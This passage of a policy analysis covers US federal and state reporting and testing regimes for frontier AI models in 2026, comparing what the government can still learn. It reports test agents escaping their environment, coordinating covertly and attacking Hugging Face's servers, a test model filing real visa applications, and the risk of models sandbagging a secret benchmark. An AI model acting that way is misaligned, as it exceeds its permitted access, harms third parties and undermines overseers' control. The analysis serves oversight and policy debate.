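3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
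4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so they might include power companies or banks.

The Commerce Department, which was central to the 2023 duty, has only a consulting role in this process, through the director of NIST, and BIS has no role.

The new trigger addresses the main objection to the 10^26 threshold, because a small, efficient model that is very good at hacking can qualify however little computing power its developer used. But developers could calculate whether a model met the old threshold, while the new trigger depends on a classified benchmark. They therefore have to ask the government whether a model qualifies, and the order doesn't require them to ask.

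The benchmark also covers much less than the 2023 order did. Of the four subjects companies had to report on in the interim period, it clearly includes only software exploits. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

The order limits the review to 30 days but sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a week. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. Officials may therefore see some companies' own test results, although the order does not require anyone to provide them.

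The order states that its section on model review does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That would not prevent BIS from sending developers another survey under section 705, because a survey is none of those things.

A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July 2026 as GOLD EAGLE. A developer whose model finds a flaw in a web browser could report it there to get it fixed. Officials would learn about the browser from such a report, but little about how often the model finds flaws or how well its safeguards work.

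#### Why the administration returned to pre-release review

Trump signed this order less than 17 months after revoking Biden's, and in it he still criticizes the "bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration. The most likely reason for the change is that AI models had become much better at hacking.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Executive Order 14409 fits this explanation, because most of its other instructions concern protecting government networks and critical infrastructure.

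The change was also fairly small. The administration had continued pre-release testing under CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which remained in force after the revocation. The new order gave security agencies a larger role in that testing and set out a procedure for it.

Later incidents increased pressure on the White House but can't explain an order signed in June. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy cites an investigation by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The White House finished its review framework a few weeks later (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking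 powers*).

#### How voluntary is the review?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS sent Anthropic a directive that within ninety minutes led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, BIS used an export control power that the government had never applied to access to an AI model. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to government-approved partners. BIS lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

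Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI agreed privately in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners vetted by the government. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot confirm firsthand.

A developer deciding whether to submit a model for voluntary review now knows that the government may be able to shut down access to it in 90 minutes. That is a strong reason to cooperate, but also a reason to be careful about what to volunteer. The June directive gives developers more reason to worry that BIS will use test results to decide on export controls, although Protect Democracy does not allege that a shared test result prompted the directive. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance with the new order.

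#### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, the measures used in testing or the date companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

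Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies, including BIS, on 1 September. It wants the text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It is not asking for the classified benchmark or threshold. It had received no records when it sued. It asked the court to order their release by 30 September, but it is unclear whether the suit has produced any.

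Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers who knew its questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. Protect Democracy argues that without access to the procedure, Congress cannot oversee the program and companies left out of early access cannot learn why.

When BIS published its proposed reporting rule in 2024, METR and other outsiders found mistakes in it. They can't check the new framework this way.

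The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has proposed a way to check the government's decisions while keeping the benchmark secret. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

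Liu accepts that outside assessment would take more time and resources but considers this manageable. Time may be the harder problem, since the government has at most 30 days with each model. The assessors could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance and reviewing only borderline decisions about particular models.

### Incident reports to the White House

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed another set of voluntary commitments at the White House. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitments focus on independent audits and stronger internal controls.

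Nine days later, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

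The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. It cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but no statute, and it named no penalty. A task force cannot create a duty for private companies with a press statement, just as the president could not create one by executive order alone in 2023.

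The task force met formally a few days later and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force is working to a 120-day timetable, which would end in early 2027. The day after the meeting, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

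An incident report usually reaches the government later than a red-team result, because it follows something that has already gone wrong. But it can describe behavior that no tester thought to look for. A model that files real visa applications has used software to influence real events, one of the 2023 order's four interim subjects. Anthropic would have had to report that behavior under the order only if the exercise counted as a red-team test.

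### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, which settles a question that BIS had left open. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

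- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights
- publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new model, with the results, no later than the day they release it
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
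- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, 100 times the maximum fine for refusing to answer a survey under section 705. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and protects employees who report serious dangers. Palisade Research had wanted BIS to offer employees similar protection.

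SB 53 is still a poor substitute for the federal duty. Companies publish most of the information, so they have to leave out details that would help an attacker, and the law lets them redact trade secrets and other sensitive material. The confidential summaries go to a state office, which may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to.

The law also has a high threshold for incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm on that scale, so Anthropic probably did not have to report the visa applications to California. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

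California is still deciding how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), argues that the state's choices will influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

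The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules. The president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and Congress has not passed an override.

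### What the government no longer learns

The table compares these channels with the five kinds of information that companies had to report under section 4.2(a).

| 2023 duty | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | State laws | White House incident demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | No known requirement | Only if a developer asks for a review of an unfinished model | No | No |
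| Security of model weights | No known requirement | No | A public description of company policy | Only after an incident |
| Red-team results | CAISI runs its own tests | Agencies test hacking ability and may ask for company results | A public summary of risk assessments | No |
| Mitigations | CAISI can test a model with and without safeguards | Officials may ask | A public summary | Only after an incident |
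| Computing clusters | No | No | No | No |
| Can the government enforce it? | No known penalty | No; participation is voluntary | Yes, with fines | No known penalty |

The gap is most complete for computing clusters. No channel requires the owner of a large cluster to report its location or computing power, so officials rely on company announcements and outside researchers' estimates. Officials have also lost advance notice of training runs. Under the duty, if they learned in April of a run planned for August, they could have arranged for specialists to test the finished model. Now they may first hear of the model when the developer offers it for testing.

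The gap in weight security is only slightly smaller. California requires companies to describe publicly how they protect their weights, but these descriptions have to be vague to be safe to publish. In June 2026 Trump also told defense and intelligence agencies to help companies secure data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. This help could include information sharing and joint testing, but the instruction does not require companies to report their defenses.

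The government has gained access to red-team results in some cases and lost it in others. Suppose a company with no CAISI agreement trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model is mediocre at hacking, but the company's own testers find that it could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus.

Under the proposed BIS rule, the company would have reported the training run in advance, and BIS could have demanded the biology results. Today the company does not have to tell the federal government anything. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking, so the model would fall below the threshold even if the company asked for a review. SB 53 would require a public summary on the day of release if the company had enough revenue. Federal officials could therefore learn of the danger from the company's website, at the same time as the public.

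If the same company had an agreement with CAISI and honored it, the government would probably be better off than under the 2023 duty, because CAISI could test the model without safeguards rather than rely on the company's description. But the current system depends on cooperation, so it works worst with the companies the government has most reason to worry about.

### Should reporting be voluntary or compulsory?

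Supporters of voluntary arrangements can point out that developers already give the government models with their safeguards removed. Such a model is far more informative than a written answer, and BIS might not have been able to demand one under section 705. Agreements are also easy to update as models change, and they don't depend on Congress renewing the Defense Production Act.

Some free-market advocates also think companies can set reasonable standards for themselves. In a Cato Institute article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the September commitments as a path to self-regulation but noted that they left other questions unanswered.

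The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service identified the main weakness of a voluntary system, which is that a major developer can decline to take part. It also warned that the criteria for covered models might be too narrow. It left Congress to decide whether the risks justify a federal requirement to test some models before release.

The Federation of American Scientists has published arguments for different approaches. In an earlier memo, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee proposed that BIS become a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities. Liu takes the voluntary review as given and looks for ways to make its decisions more credible. Independent assessors would help the government judge the models it receives, but not models that developers withhold.

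Compulsory reporting can discourage thorough testing, as Kolt and colleagues warned, and it puts sensitive information about many companies in one place. The voluntary framework also concentrates sensitive information. The Congressional Research Service warned that model details and cyber-threat data held in federal systems could attract attackers.

The best solution is probably to combine compulsory notice with voluntary access. Companies would have to send the government a short notice of their large models and clusters, and CAISI could then ask for access to the models that matter most. If a developer refused, BIS could demand its test results under section 705. Companies that already cooperate would have little extra work, and the others could no longer keep their large models and clusters hidden from the government.

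### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

All three would set up evaluations of advanced models, so the government would get test results without relying on a company's goodwill. They differ in how the results would reach it:

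- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, includes evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards for companies to report against.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer would presumably have to submit enough evidence for the regulator to decide.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see tests as they happened, including failed or inconclusive ones that a company might leave out of a report. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.
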